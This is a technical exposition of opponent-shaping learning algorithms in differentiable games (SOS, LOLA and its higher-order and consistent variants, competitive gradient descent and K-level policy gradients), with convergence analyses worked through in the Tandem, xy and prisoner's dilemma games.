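For a small enough α, SOS has three properties in any differentiable game whose losses have continuous third derivatives:

1. If the agents start close enough to a stable fixed point with an invertible Hessian, they converge to it.
2. If they converge at all, they converge to a fixed point of the game.
3. If they start at random near a strict saddle, they have zero probability of converging to it. A strict saddle is a fixed point where the Hessian has an eigenvalue with negative real part, such as the origin when both losses are xy.

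The proof of convergence begins with LookAhead. Close to a fixed point, one LookAhead step multiplies the agents' displacement from it by approximately I − α(I − αHₒ)H. By Ostrowski's theorem, the agents converge if every eigenvalue of this matrix has absolute value below 1. For small α, that holds when every eigenvalue of (I − αHₒ)H has positive real part.

In the zero-sum xy game, the Hessian H has eigenvalues i and −i, whose real part is zero. Since Hₒ = H here, LookAhead multiplies the Hessian by I − αH, which turns i into (1 − αi)i = α + i. The real part is now positive, so LookAhead agents spiral inward, whereas naive learners spiral outward.

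For the general case, Letcher and colleagues considered every direction u in which the agents could be displaced from equilibrium. If uᵀHu is positive, the naive part of the step already pulls the agents back, and a small correction does not change that. If uᵀHu is zero, the Hessian can only rotate the displacement, and it must do so because it is invertible. LookAhead's correction then adds an inward pull proportional to α, as in the xy game. A change of coordinates accounts for the second derivatives that Hₒ leaves out.

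This result also holds for SOS because of the small-gradient rule. Close to a fixed point, p equals ‖ξ‖², which shrinks with the square of the distance, so the shaping term has no effect on the matrix above. The second property follows from the direction rule. Agents can settle only where ξₚ tends to zero, which means ξ₀ must be zero, and for small α, ξ₀ is zero only where ξ is zero.

For strict saddles, the proof uses the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems. The update stretches displacements near such a point in at least one direction, so the starting points from which agents converge to it form a set of zero volume.

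The convergence theorem doesn't cover the Tandem game, because the game's Hessian has determinant zero. Its stable points form a line, and nothing pulls the agents towards a particular one. We therefore have to rely on the direct calculation. Close to the line, SOS behaves like LookAhead, which multiplies the distance to the line by 0.68 at each step when α = 0.1.

The theorem also gives no value for a "small enough" α. Letcher generated a million random Hessians for two to five agents and looked for the rate below which the eigenvalue condition always held. The median was 0.19 and the lowest value was 0.03, so Letcher suggested an α of around 0.1. The experiments on the prisoner's dilemma used α = 1, so the guarantee may not cover them. Willi and colleagues later proved that SOS diverges in the zero-sum xy game whenever α exceeds 1, which shows that the guarantee can fail at high rates.

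Local convergence also doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is a good one. The small-gradient rule suppresses shaping near every fixed point, including those that shaping might help agents escape. For this reason, the researchers set b to only 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the thesis reports that the results depended on b being small.

### The 2018 experiments with SOS

Letcher and colleagues ran SOS and LOLA 300 times each in the Tandem game, from random starts near the origin and with α = 0.1. SOS agents reached an average loss of 0 and LOLA agents reached 4/9, as the algebra predicts. The weight p fell towards zero as the SOS agents approached the line.

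The prisoner's dilemma experiment showed that SOS had kept LOLA's ability to produce cooperation. The thesis gives figures for this experiment, again from 300 runs per algorithm, and for a "dual game" that combines two separate problems. The first problem has two stable fixed points. Each agent's loss is about −3.86 at one and 0.09 at the other, and shaping helps the agents reach the one with the lower loss. The second problem is an early version of the Tandem game, with stable points wherever the agents' parameters add up to 10.

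| Both agents | Prisoner's dilemma: average loss | Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat score | Dual game: average loss | Dual game: reached the better fixed point | Dual game: stayed on the stable line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.00 | 20.3% | −1.89 | 49.3% | 100% |
| LookAhead | 1.93 | 24.2% | −1.90 | 50.3% | 100% |
| LOLA | 1.09 | 80.3% | 0.59 | 99.9% | 0% |
| SOS | 1.06 | 78.9% | −3.85 | 99.8% | 100% |

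The tit-for-tat score is the share of the five situations in which both agents act as tit-for-tat players would. Two agents that always defect meet this standard only after mutual defection, so they score 20 per cent without reciprocating at all. This explains the 20 per cent that Foerster and colleagues reported for naive learners.

Only SOS did well in both parts of the dual game. Letcher built the game to show this, so the result demonstrates that one algorithm can have both strengths, but not how often a game requires both.

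A less contrived test used generative adversarial networks, both with six layers of 384 units. The generator had to reproduce data that fell into many separate clusters. Naive learners kept producing a few clusters and jumping between them, while LookAhead covered all the clusters, but very slowly. SOS and LOLA both covered them within 8,000 steps. After 8,000 to 10,000 steps, LOLA often moved away from the correct distribution, whereas SOS stayed there. Letcher and colleagues mention this drift without plotting it, but one would expect it from an algorithm that does not preserve fixed points.

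### The diagnosis in 2018

Letcher's thesis attributes arrogance to two false assumptions, that a LOLA agent can influence its opponent's current step and that the opponent is naive. The naivety assumption became the better-known explanation, and it suggests an obvious fix, giving each agent a correct model of the other.

There were already reasons to doubt this diagnosis. LookAhead also assumes a naive opponent, yet it never leaves a fixed point. Letcher also tried agents that assume a LOLA opponent, in the early version of the Tandem game with α = 0.05, where the symmetric equilibrium is x = y = 5. LOLA agents stopped at 5.28 and lost 3 each, while the more sophisticated agents stopped at 5.23 and lost about 2.4 each. This small improvement was not a fair test of the diagnosis, because the new agents were also wrong about each other. Willi and colleagues ran a fair test in 2022 and found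 that even agents with correct models of each other can leave every stable fixed point.

SOS does not correct LOLA's model of the opponent. Both of its ingredients, LookAhead and the shaping term, assume that the opponent takes the naive step −α∇₂L₂, so two SOS agents misjudge each other just as two LOLA agents do. Willi and colleagues call its corrections "ad-hoc" for this reason. Qiao and colleagues still described SOS as a significant advance over LOLA in 2024, which is fair with respect to stability.

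Letcher considered setting p by comparing each predicted step with the step the opponent actually took, but set the idea aside in the thesis as too ad hoc. In the Tandem game, such an agent would notice that its partner was not yielding and stop pushing. SOS agents stop pushing because of the direction of their gradients or because those gradients have become small. They keep predicting the steps a naive opponent would take, however often those predictions fail.

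## When each agent models the other's modelling: the recursion and its convergence

SOS keeps its agents stable but leaves their false predictions in place. The more direct remedy is to correct the predictions. If agent 2 is a LOLA agent, agent 1 can predict a LOLA step instead of a naive one and differentiate through that. Agent 2 can then do the same to agent 1, and so on. Willi and colleagues define the whole sequence, higher-order LOLA (HOLA), by a pair of equations:

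h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)]

h₂ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + h₁ⁿ, θ₂)]

Here h₁ⁿ is agent 1's update at order n (n is an index, not a power), and α is both the look-ahead rate and the step size. At order 0, each agent predicts that the other will not move, which is naive learning. Order 1 is exact LOLA, and order 2 is the right response to a LOLA opponent. If the updates approach a limit as n grows, that limit is infinite-order LOLA (iLOLA). Two agents that use iLOLA correctly predict each other's updates, provided that the derivatives of the updates also converge.

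A learner of order n needs derivatives of order n + 1. A naive learner, at order 0, needs only the first derivatives of its loss. LOLA, at order 1, differentiates through those, which takes second derivatives, and an order 2 learner differentiates through LOLA's update, which takes third derivatives. Foerster and colleagues could compute the third derivatives in the prisoner's dilemma, where formulas give the expected losses, but considered them too noisy to estimate from sampled play.

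### The 2018 test of going deeper

Foerster and colleagues tested whether an agent could exploit a LOLA agent by reasoning one level further. They paired naive and LOLA agents with each of three opponents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with derivatives calculated from a formula. The table gives the average loss per round, with the row agent's loss first.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
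|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.99, 1.99 | 1.54, 1.28 | 1.46, 1.46 |
| **LOLA** | 1.28, 1.54 | 1.04, 1.04 | 1.14, 1.17 |

A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA whether its opponent is naive, LOLA or second-order. Going one level deeper does not help. Against a LOLA opponent, a second-order agent has a loss of 1.17, compared with 1.04 for a LOLA agent. Against a naive opponent, the losses are 1.46 and 1.28. Foerster and colleagues took this to suggest that a pair of LOLA agents might be stable, with no arms race to ever higher orders.

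The result against LOLA is surprising because LOLA is the only opponent that the second-order agent models correctly. But that model is correct only for the next step, and the agent's long-run losses depend on where hundreds of such steps lead.

The test is too small to settle the question of an arms race. It covers one game and one step size, 0.5, and Foerster and colleagues give no spread for the averages. In their main experiment, the losses of LOLA pairs had a standard deviation of 0.19, so a gap of 0.13 is meaningful only if the results were averaged over many runs. The table also has no entry for two second-order agents, which might have done as well as two LOLA agents or better. In Letcher's early Tandem game, such a pair lost slightly less than two LOLA agents did. Foerster and colleagues called their results initial and noted that an adversary could exploit a LOLA learner by using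 global search instead of gradients.

### The Tandem game, order by order

In the Tandem game, where rider 1's loss is (x + y)² − 2x, one can work out every order by hand. Let s again stand for x + y, and suppose that at order n each rider's update is aₙs + cₙ. At order n + 1, rider 1 expects y to change by that amount and minimises

(s + aₙs + cₙ)² − 2x = (uₙs + cₙ)² − 2x, where uₙ = 1 + aₙ

The number uₙ measures how much of a push survives. If rider 1 raises x by one unit, the sum is higher by uₙ units once the partner has responded. The slope of the loss in x is 2uₙ(uₙs + cₙ) − 2. Multiplying it by −α gives the next update, which again has the form of a number times s plus a constant:

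uₙ₊₁ = 1 − 2αuₙ²

cₙ₊₁ = −2α(uₙcₙ − 1)

A partner who does not move corresponds to u = 1 and c = 0, so the calculation starts there. At α = 0.1 it gives

| Order | u | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.800 | −0.200s + 0.200 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.872 | −0.128s + 0.168 |
| 2 | 0.848 | −0.152s + 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.856 | −0.144s + 0.171 |
| Limit | 0.854 | −0.146s + 0.171 |

The values of u alternately overshoot and undershoot their limit. A naive partner yields by 0.2 for each unit of pressure, which makes pushing attractive, so a LOLA agent yields less. Pushing a LOLA agent is less rewarding, so a second-order agent yields more than a LOLA agent. The swings shrink with each order, and the updates converge.

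Whether they settle depends on α. The limit must satisfy u = 1 − 2αu², whose positive solution is

u = (√(1 + 8α) − 1)/(4α)

Close to this value, each further order multiplies the remaining error by −4αu, which equals 1 − √(1 + 8α). The error shrinks when that factor is smaller than 1 in size, that is, when

α < 3/8

Below this rate the sequence also can't alternate forever between two values of u, because such a pair exists only when α exceeds 3/8. The constant c converges too, since its errors shrink about twice as much per order as those of u. This threshold follows directly from Willi and colleagues' recursion, though they do not state it.

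Convergence slows as α approaches the threshold. Reducing the error in u a thousandfold takes about 3 orders at α = 0.01, 7 at α = 0.1 and 41 at α = 0.3. High orders cause no difficulty here because every update is linear, but in a game with curved losses, 41 orders would require computing 42nd derivatives.

At α = 0.5 the updates do not converge as the order rises. From order 1 onwards they alternate between +1 and −(x + y). At this value of α, a naive partner fully offsets any increase in the agent's parameter, so the LOLA agent (order 1) treats an increase as carrying no penalty and adds 1 whatever the current values of x and y. The second-order agent models a partner that adds 1 whatever the other agent does, so its own update is −(x + y). That update also fully offsets any increase, so the third-order agent adds 1 again.

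At α = 1 they grow without limit. Willi and colleagues proved by induction that order n is then

2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y)

At any point on the line x + y = 1, where naive learners would not move, the predicted steps are 0, 4, 12 and 28 for orders 0 to 3. The part of the step that depends on x + y is the same at every order, while the constant term roughly doubles from one order to the next.

These updates also let us revisit the 2018 question. Suppose a second-order agent meets a LOLA agent in the Tandem game with α = 0.1. The sum of their parameters settles at about 1.21, but the LOLA agent keeps raising its parameter by 0.013 at each step while the second-order agent lowers its own by the same amount. As a result, the LOLA agent's loss falls indefinitely and the second-order agent's rises. The second-order agent predicts its partner's update perfectly, but it foresees a partner that yields little,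 and its best response one step ahead is to yield. The LOLA agent gains from its false belief because that belief makes it yield less. In the 2018 experiment, too, the second-order agent ended slightly behind its LOLA partner, with a loss of 1.17 against 1.14.

### Checking the threshold against published losses

Willi and colleagues measured how far an agent of each order is from correctly modelling an opponent of the same order. Their measure, the consistency loss, compares the agent's update with the exact shaping response to the opponent's update. In HOLA, the exact response to order n is order n + 1, so the loss at order n is the gap between the updates of those two orders. If the recursion converges, the loss must shrink towards zero.

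They averaged this loss over 1,000 random points in the Tandem game, with x and y between −1 and 1. The recursion above closely reproduces their figures if one divides each gap by α, squares it and adds the results for the two agents. Each cell shows the calculated value, then the published one.

| α | Order 1 (LOLA) | Order 2 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.079 / 0.08 | 0.0092 / 0.009 | 0.0000018 / 0.000002 |
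| 0.3 | 2.54 / 2.61 | 2.09 / 2.05 | 0.59 / 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 / 12.81 | 13.3 / 14.05 | 13.3 / 12.35 |
| 1 | 128 / 128 | 512 / 512 | 131,072 / 131,072 |

(Willi and colleagues label the middle column as third-order LOLA. At α = 1 the third order would give 2,048, however, and their figures fit order 2 at all four rates, so the label is probably off by one.)

The losses fall with each order at rates of 0.1 and 0.3, stay level at 0.5 apart from sampling noise, and explode at 1. This fits a threshold of 3/8, but it would also fit one of, say, 0.45, because no results are published for rates between 0.3 and 0.5.

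The threshold differs between games. In matching pennies, going from LOLA to fourth order reduced the loss from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁹ at α = 1, but raised it from 0.005 to 0.15 at α = 5. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same change reduced the loss from 0.002 to 9 × 10⁻⁸ at α = 0.03, but at α = 1 the fourth-order loss was 381. The 2018 test used a single step size, so it can't show much about the higher orders, which behave quite differently at different step sizes.

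The thresholds differ because the effect of α depends on the strength of the interaction, measured by the size of the mixed second derivatives. The xy game is the simplest example. If agent 1's update at some order is −(Ax + By) and agent 2's is Bx − Ay, the next order replaces A with 2αB and B with α(1 − A). Applying this twice replaces A with 2α²(1 − A), so the recursion converges when 2α² is below 1, or α is below about 0.71. Near the 50/50 point, matching pennies with payoffs of ±1 and log-odds as parameters is close to the xy game, but the interaction is a quarter as strong. Its threshold there should be four times as high, about 2.8, which lies between the two published rates.

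### The same recursion without shaping

The recursion becomes much simpler without the shaping term, when an agent of order n + 1 responds to an opponent of order n as a LookAhead agent responds to a naive one. If fⁿ stands for the updates of both agents at order n, the recursion (with the first-order Taylor approximation) is

fⁿ⁺¹ = −αξ − αHₒfⁿ

where ξ is the simultaneous gradient and Hₒ holds the mixed second derivatives. Starting from no movement, the orders build up a geometric series:

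−α(ξ − αHₒξ + α²Hₒ²ξ − …)

The first term of the series is naive learning, and its first two terms together give LookAhead. Every order needs only first and second derivatives, because the agents never differentiate through a predicted step. The series converges when every eigenvalue of αHₒ is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

In the Tandem game Hₒ has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the recursion converges when α < 1/2. At α = 0.1 the successive updates are (s − 1) multiplied by −0.2, −0.16, −0.168 and so on, and the multipliers approach −0.1667. Every update is zero on the line s = 1, so none of these agents leaves a fixed point. In the xy game the recursion converges when α < 1. Shaping lowers the highest learning rate at which the agents' predictions converge, from 0.5 to 0.375 in the Tandem game and from 1 to 0.71 in the xy game.

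When a geometric series converges, its sum has a closed form, which here is

−α(I + αHₒ)⁻¹ξ

Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, reached the same formula by another route. An ordinary gradient step is the exact solution of a small problem: minimise a straight-line approximation of the loss, plus a penalty for moving far. With two agents, a straight-line approximation leaves out any interaction between them. Schäfer and Anandkumar therefore added the simplest term that includes one, the product of the two agents' steps with the mixed second derivatives. If d₁ and d₂ are the steps, agent 1 minimises

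d₁ᵀ∇₁L₁ + d₁ᵀ∇₁₂L₁d₂ + ‖d₁‖²/(2α)

and agent 2 minimises the corresponding expression. (Terms that depend only on the other agent's step don't affect the choice.) This small game has a single Nash equilibrium whenever the matrix I + αHₒ is invertible, and the agents take the steps that it prescribes. The method is competitive gradient descent (CGD).

CGD also works at rates where the series diverges, because it solves for the agents' mutual responses directly instead of approaching them one prediction at a time. In the Tandem game, each CGD step multiplies the distance from the line by (1 − 2α)/(1 + 2α), which has absolute value below 1 for every positive α. In the xy game, a naive step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α², while a CGD step divides it by the same factor, so CGD converges faster at higher rates.

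Schäfer and Anandkumar compared CGD with naive learning, LookAhead and three other methods on versions of the xy game, using a step size of 0.2. When they made the interaction six times as strong, every method but CGD diverged. They also trained a small generative adversarial network on data with two clusters. CGD reproduced both clusters at each of four step sizes, while the three methods compared with it in that test all cycled at first and then diverged. Schäfer and Anandkumar proved convergence only for zero-sum games.

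Each step takes a moderate amount of computation. A standard iterative solver uses only products of the matrix Hₒ with vectors, so an agent never has to write out Hₒ or invert it. Each product takes little more computation than a gradient.

### Why competitive gradient descent is not higher-order LOLA

Schäfer and Anandkumar described their series as a chain of reasoning of the form "I think that they think that I think". The first partial sum is the best step if the opponent stays put, the second is the best if the opponent believes that its own opponent stays put, and so on until the Nash equilibrium. They wrote that summing the series "would recover high order LOLA", and that its first two terms coincide with LOLA. If that were true, CGD would be a formula for infinite-order LOLA that needs no high-order derivatives.

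The part about the first two terms has some basis. In a zero-sum game L₂ = −L₁, so LOLA's shaping term, −α∇₁₂L₂∇₂L₁, equals LookAhead's response term, −α∇₁₂L₁∇₂L₂. The 2018 version of LOLA kept the shaping term and dropped the response term, so in zero-sum games it takes the same steps as LookAhead. Schäfer and Anandkumar focused on these games.

Even there, the 2018 rule matches the CGD series only at first order. In the xy game, the rule gives the same step at second order as at first, while the next term in the CGD series changes the step. The rule's step stays the same because, without the response term, an agent considers only how its own parameter changes the opponent's step, and that effect is the same whether the opponent is naive or a LOLA agent.

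Willi and colleagues disproved the general claim in 2022, with the Tandem game as their counterexample. The LOLA shaping term there is proportional to x + y, so LOLA differs from the first two terms of the series everywhere except on the line x + y = 0. For the rest of the series they argued by contradiction:

1. Suppose that every partial sum of the series equals HOLA of the same order.
2. Then the limits are equal too, so CGD is infinite-order LOLA whenever α is below 1/2.
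3. Infinite-order LOLA is its own exact shaping response, so CGD must be as well.
4. In the Tandem game, the exact shaping response to a CGD agent differs from the CGD step by 4α²(x + y + 2α)/(1 + 2α)², which is zero only on the line x + y = −2α.

If α = 0.1 and the agents' parameters are on the line x + y = 1, CGD leaves them unchanged. But an agent that knows its partner uses CGD, and that differentiates through the partner's response, would raise its parameter by 0.033 because it expects the partner to lower its own. CGD agents predict each other's steps correctly to first order but do not consider how to change them. Willi and colleagues also proved that the series recovers LookAhead at every order.

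In experiments on the Tandem game, CGD reached a different outcome from eighth-order LOLA. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, CGD agents defected even at a high look-ahead rate.

*Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) had already repeated the mistaken claim. It adapted CGD to reinforcement learning and described LOLA as the first two terms of the series and its own method as the infinite recursion. All six of its games are competitive, so the description of LOLA is correct for the 2018 rule, but the infinite recursion is that of LookAhead. In a simple soccer game, agents trained with the method won 74 per cent of matches against agents trained with naive policy gradients, and a second version won 85 per cent against its own naive counterpart.

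### Level-k gradients and what they leave out

LookAhead can also be computed without second derivatives. An agent that knows what its opponent's strategy will be after the next step can compute its ordinary gradient at that point, instead of correcting the old gradient with a matrix. *Recursive Reasoning in Minimax Games* (Liu and Pavel, 2022) applies this idea to games in which one agent minimises what the other maximises. Liu and Pavel's method, level-k gradient play, needs no second derivatives, and they showed that its prediction of the agents' future strategies becomes accurate as k increases. They proposed it mainly to stabilise the training of generative adversarial networks.

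Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to any number of agents with any combination of losses. At each update, their algorithm (KPG) works as follows:

1. Every agent computes an ordinary gradient step, which gives a first set of predicted parameters.
2. Every agent goes back to its original parameters and computes its gradient again, this time with the other agents at their predicted parameters.
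3. The agents repeat the second operation until they have done K rounds in all, and only the last round counts as the actual update.

One round (K = 1) gives naive learning, and two rounds (K = 2) give LookAhead without the Taylor approximation. However large K is, each agent ends only one gradient step from where it started. The extra rounds change the direction of that step so that it fits better with the other agents' steps.

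Reddi and colleagues proved that the predictions converge as K grows if the step size η satisfies

η < 1/(L(n − 1))

where n is the number of agents and L limits how fast any agent's gradient can change as the others move. In the Tandem game L = 2 and n = 2, which gives the same threshold of 1/2 as the geometric series. The guaranteed range shrinks as the number of agents grows.

They also present a theorem that, for finite K, agents near an equilibrium converge to it if the step size is small relative to their interactions. This condition is too weak. The xy game meets it for every η below 1, but K = 1 is naive learning, which spirals away from the equilibrium at any step size. The theorem may well hold for larger K under further conditions, and K = 2 does converge in the xy game.

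The experiments are larger than any in the LOLA literature of 2018. Reddi and colleagues added K = 2 to existing algorithms for training teams and ran each test with ten random seeds. In SMAX, where a squad of units fights a scripted enemy in a simplified version of the game StarCraft II, their version of the algorithm MAPPO matched or beat every rival on 9 of 11 maps. In SMAC, which uses StarCraft II itself, their version of the algorithm FACMAC was the only method to win more than 5 per cent of battles on two notoriously difficult maps. On average it improved on plain FACMAC by 98 per cent in SMAC and by 114 per cent in robot simulations where several agents each control some of the joints. Reddi and colleagues caution that these averages are inflated because plain FACMAC hardly solved some of the environments.

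Some of the improvement over FACMAC may also come from the optimiser, because the KPG agents used RMSProp while the other methods used Adam. Reddi and colleagues chose RMSProp because Adam's memory of past gradients weakened the benefit of a better current gradient. In SMAX, MAPPO used Adam both with and without KPG, so that comparison is cleaner.

The gains mostly levelled off after the first extra level (K = 2), although in one test the agents needed more than two levels to find a better policy. K = 2 added 28 per cent to FACMAC's running time, and K = 5 added 106 per cent. The algorithm uses only first derivatives at every level, so it avoids the noise that makes higher-order LOLA impractical. It also needs no new episodes for the extra levels. The MAPPO version, for instance, reuses the original episodes and reweights them by how likely the predicted policies are to produce the same actions.

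Reddi and colleagues compared KPG with one shaping method, POLA, which Zhao and colleagues developed from LOLA in 2022. POLA scored 88 per cent below plain FACMAC in SMAC and 106 per cent below it in the robot simulations. But these are team tasks, and shaping has little to offer when all agents have the same loss. With L₁ = L₂, LOLA's shaping term is identical to LookAhead's response term, as it is in zero-sum games. The two terms differ when interests partly conflict, as in the Tandem game and the prisoner's dilemma, but KPG's benchmarks include no such game.

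The earlier example of Alice and Bob shows the effect of leaving out the shaping term. Alice cooperates with probability p after Bob has cooperated and q after he has defected, and all probabilities start at 0.5. With LookAhead, Alice predicts that Bob's probability of cooperating will fall by α and treats that prediction as fixed. Her slopes are then 0.48 − 0.96α for p and 0.48 + 0.96α for q. She lowers both whenever α is below 0.5, the largest value for which Bob's predicted probability is valid. With the shaping term included, she raises p once α exceeds 0.1.

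## Solving for mutually consistent update rules

Higher-order LOLA corrects an agent's model of its opponent one order at a time, and at high look-ahead rates the corrections never settle. The alternative is to write down the conditions that two correct models would meet and solve for them directly. Let f₁(θ₁, θ₂) and f₂(θ₁, θ₂) be update rules, functions that turn both agents' current parameters into each agent's next step. Willi and colleagues define the pair as consistent if these two equations hold for all values of the parameters:

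f₁ = −α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)]

f₂ = −α∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)]

In the first equation, the left side is the step agent 1 takes, and the right side is the step that follows from LOLA's reasoning when the opponent's rule is f₂. When both equations hold, each agent shapes the other's learning and is right about the rule the other uses.

The unknowns here are whole functions. Agent 1's parameters affect agent 2's step, so the gradient in the first equation includes the slope of f₂:

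f₁ = −α[∇₁L₁ + (∇₁f₂)ᵀ∇₂L₁], with both gradients of L₁ taken at (θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

This makes the pair a system of partial differential equations, which may have no solution, one solution or many.

### Infinite-order LOLA as a fixed point

The two right-hand sides together define an operator, Ψ, which turns any pair of update rules into the pair of exact shaping responses to them. If neither agent moves, Ψ returns naive learning. Applied to naive learning it returns LOLA, and in general it turns order n into order n + 1. A consistent pair is one that Ψ leaves unchanged, which makes it a fixed point of Ψ. (This is a different kind of fixed point from those of a game.)

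Applying an operator repeatedly doesn't always lead to its fixed point. For example, the equation x = 3 − 2x has the solution x = 1, but starting from x = 2 and substituting repeatedly gives −1, 5, −7 and so on, moving further from the solution each time. Higher-order LOLA can diverge in the same way even when a consistent pair of update rules exists.

Where the recursion does converge, its limit solves the equations. The argument takes four steps:

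1. Suppose that the order-n updates hⁿ approach a limit h at every point, and that the slopes ∇₁h₂ⁿ and ∇₂h₁ⁿ approach the corresponding slopes of h.
2. Ψ(hⁿ) depends only on those updates, those slopes and the gradients of the losses, which are continuous. Therefore Ψ(hⁿ) approaches Ψ(h).
3. But Ψ(hⁿ) is hⁿ⁺¹, which approaches h.
4. A sequence can't have two different limits, so Ψ(h) = h.

The argument needs the condition on slopes because an agent that shapes its opponent relies on these slopes, and functions can converge even when their slopes do not. For example, the function sin(n²x)/n shrinks to zero everywhere as n grows, but its slope at x = 0 is n.

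### Training two networks to agree

Consistent LOLA (COLA), which Willi and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces f₁ and f₂ with two neural networks. Each network receives both agents' parameters and outputs one agent's step. Training goes as follows:

1. Sample pairs (θ₁, θ₂) at random from a chosen region.
2. At each pair, measure the mismatch between the two sides of each consistency equation. For agent 1 it is ‖f₁ + α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)]‖.
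3. Change the weights of both networks by a gradient step that reduces the average of the summed mismatches.
4. Repeat until the average stops falling.

Only then do the agents start learning the game, with the finished networks supplying their updates.

COLA needs no derivatives beyond the second. The mismatch contains first derivatives of the losses and of the networks, and step 3 differentiates it once more, with respect to the weights. The networks replace all the lower-order updates that higher-order LOLA has to differentiate through.

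Training COLA's networks requires both agents' loss functions and a shared look-ahead rate, and using them requires each agent to know the other's current parameters. Lee and colleagues list these requirements among the drawbacks that motivated their 2026 method, along with the need to fit new networks for each game. The update rules are also consistent only as a pair, so a COLA agent facing a naive learner predicts the wrong steps, just as a LOLA agent does when facing another LOLA agent.

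### More than one consistent pair

In the Tandem game, with losses (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, one can solve the equations by hand. At α = 1, with s again standing for x + y, the agents' rules are consistent if both use −½(s − 2) or if both use −2(s + 1).

To check the rule −2(s + 1), suppose agent 2 uses it. Agent 1 then expects the sum to become s − 2(s + 1) = −(s + 2), so its loss after that step is (s + 2)² − 2x. The slope in x is 2(s + 1), and multiplying by −1 gives back −2(s + 1). The same check works for −½(s − 2).

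If both agents use the rule −½(s − 2), they reach s = 2 after one step and stay there. If both use −2(s + 1), each step multiplies s + 1 by −3, so s goes from 1 to −7, then to 17, and never settles.

An agent that uses −2(s + 1) withdraws by two units whenever its partner pushes by one. The best response one step ahead to a partner that overreacts like this is to overreact in the same way. Requiring consistency rules out false predictions, but not strange predictions that come true because both agents hold them.

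Willi and colleagues found two linear solutions for every positive α. Both have the form

2αu(1 − us), where u = (±√(1 + 8α) − 1)/(4α)

The solution with the plus sign is the limit of higher-order LOLA, which exists only when α is below 3/8. Each step multiplies the distance from the resting point by 2u − 1. This factor is always between −1 and 1 for the plus sign and below −1 for the minus sign, so only agents that use the plus rule converge, and they do so at every look-ahead rate.

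COLA could in principle learn either rule, but the published results suggest that it learns the convergent one. Willi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between COLA's updates and LOLA's, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and −1 for updates in opposite directions. At α = 1, COLA scored 0.94, whereas over the region they sampled, the rule −½(s − 2) would score 1 and the rule −2(s + 1) would score −0.75.

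### Correct predictions do not cure arrogance

Two LOLA agents leave the stable fixed points of the Tandem game because each expects the other to yield. If that expectation were wrong only because each agent assumes the other is a naive learner, consistent agents would stay on the line s = 1.

Consistent update rules do not preserve the game's stable fixed points, which lie on the line s = 1. On that line, the rule −2(s + 1) moves each agent by −4, and the better-behaved rule −½(s − 2) moves each by +½. Willi and colleagues use the first rule as the example in their proof, and they also proved that no linear consistent pair, at any α, preserves more than one of the stable fixed points.

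A linear rule that is zero at two points on the line s = 1 must be a multiple of s − 1. If agent 2's rule is a(s − 1), agent 1's only reason to leave the line is that its move would change agent 2's step at a rate of a. Agent 1 therefore stays only if a is zero, and the same holds for agent 2. But then neither agent ever moves, and the right response to an opponent that never moves is a naive step, so the two rules are not mutually consistent.

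The proof leaves open whether curved rules could do better. If both agents use the same rule g(s), the two equations become one:

g = −2α[(1 + g′)(s + g) − 1]

This is an ordinary differential equation with infinitely many solutions, and near the line one of them has g(1) = 0, so it keeps the agents where they are. But that solution doesn't extend to all values of s. At α = 0.1, for instance, its slope becomes infinite at about s = 0.64. Working through the other cases shows that every smooth solution defined for all values of s moves the agents off the line.

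How far consistent agents end up from the line is also a matter of calculation. The convergent rule is zero at

x + y = (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2

where the agents' average loss, s² − s, is exactly 2α. The table compares this outcome with those of other pairs at α = 0.1. All the figures are calculated from the update rules, not measured in experiments.

| Both agents use | Sum at rest | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
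| Naive learning (order 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Taylor LOLA | 1.333 | 0.444 |
| Exact LOLA (order 1) | 1.313 | 0.410 |
| Second-order LOLA | 1.122 | 0.137 |
| Third-order LOLA | 1.190 | 0.225 |
| The consistent rule | 1.171 | 0.200 |

Consistency more than halves the damage that LOLA does here but does not remove it. Better predictions don't reliably lead to better outcomes. Second-order agents mispredict each other but still do better than consistent agents. Naive learners, which assume the other agent won't change, do best.

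At the consistent resting point, each agent correctly predicts that the other will stay put. If the other's parameter stayed fixed, lowering its own parameter would reduce each agent's loss by 0.342 per unit. But for each unit that one agent lowers its parameter, the other's rule adds 0.146 to its own next step, which raises the first agent's loss by 0.146 × 2 × 1.171 = 0.342. The two effects cancel, so neither agent moves.

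Letcher blamed LOLA's arrogance on two false assumptions, that agent 2 is naive and that it can react immediately to agent 1's step. Consistency corrects only the first. Letcher had warned in 2018 that the second would stop higher-order LOLA from preserving fixed points, so the 2022 result refutes only half of the original diagnosis.

The delay may not be the whole explanation. Suppose agent 1 once pushes slightly harder than its rule prescribes, and both agents then return to the consistent rule. They get back to the same sum by easing off equally, so agent 1 reverses only half of its push and agent 2 gives up an equal amount. This leaves agent 1's loss permanently lower and agent 2's permanently higher, so pushing benefits agent 1 even with the delay. Each agent in this game gains when the other yields, even if it models the other accurately.

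### Behaviour at high look-ahead rates

Consistency has a clearer benefit in the zero-sum game with losses xy and −xy. Here Willi and colleagues found exactly one linear solution:

f₁ = −α(y + 2αx)/(1 + 2α²) and f₂ = −α(−x + 2αy)/(1 + 2α²)

Under the mutually consistent update rules, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 + α²)/(1 + 2α²)². The factor is 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴ for LOLA and 1 + α² for naive learning.

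| α | Naive | LOLA | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.222 |
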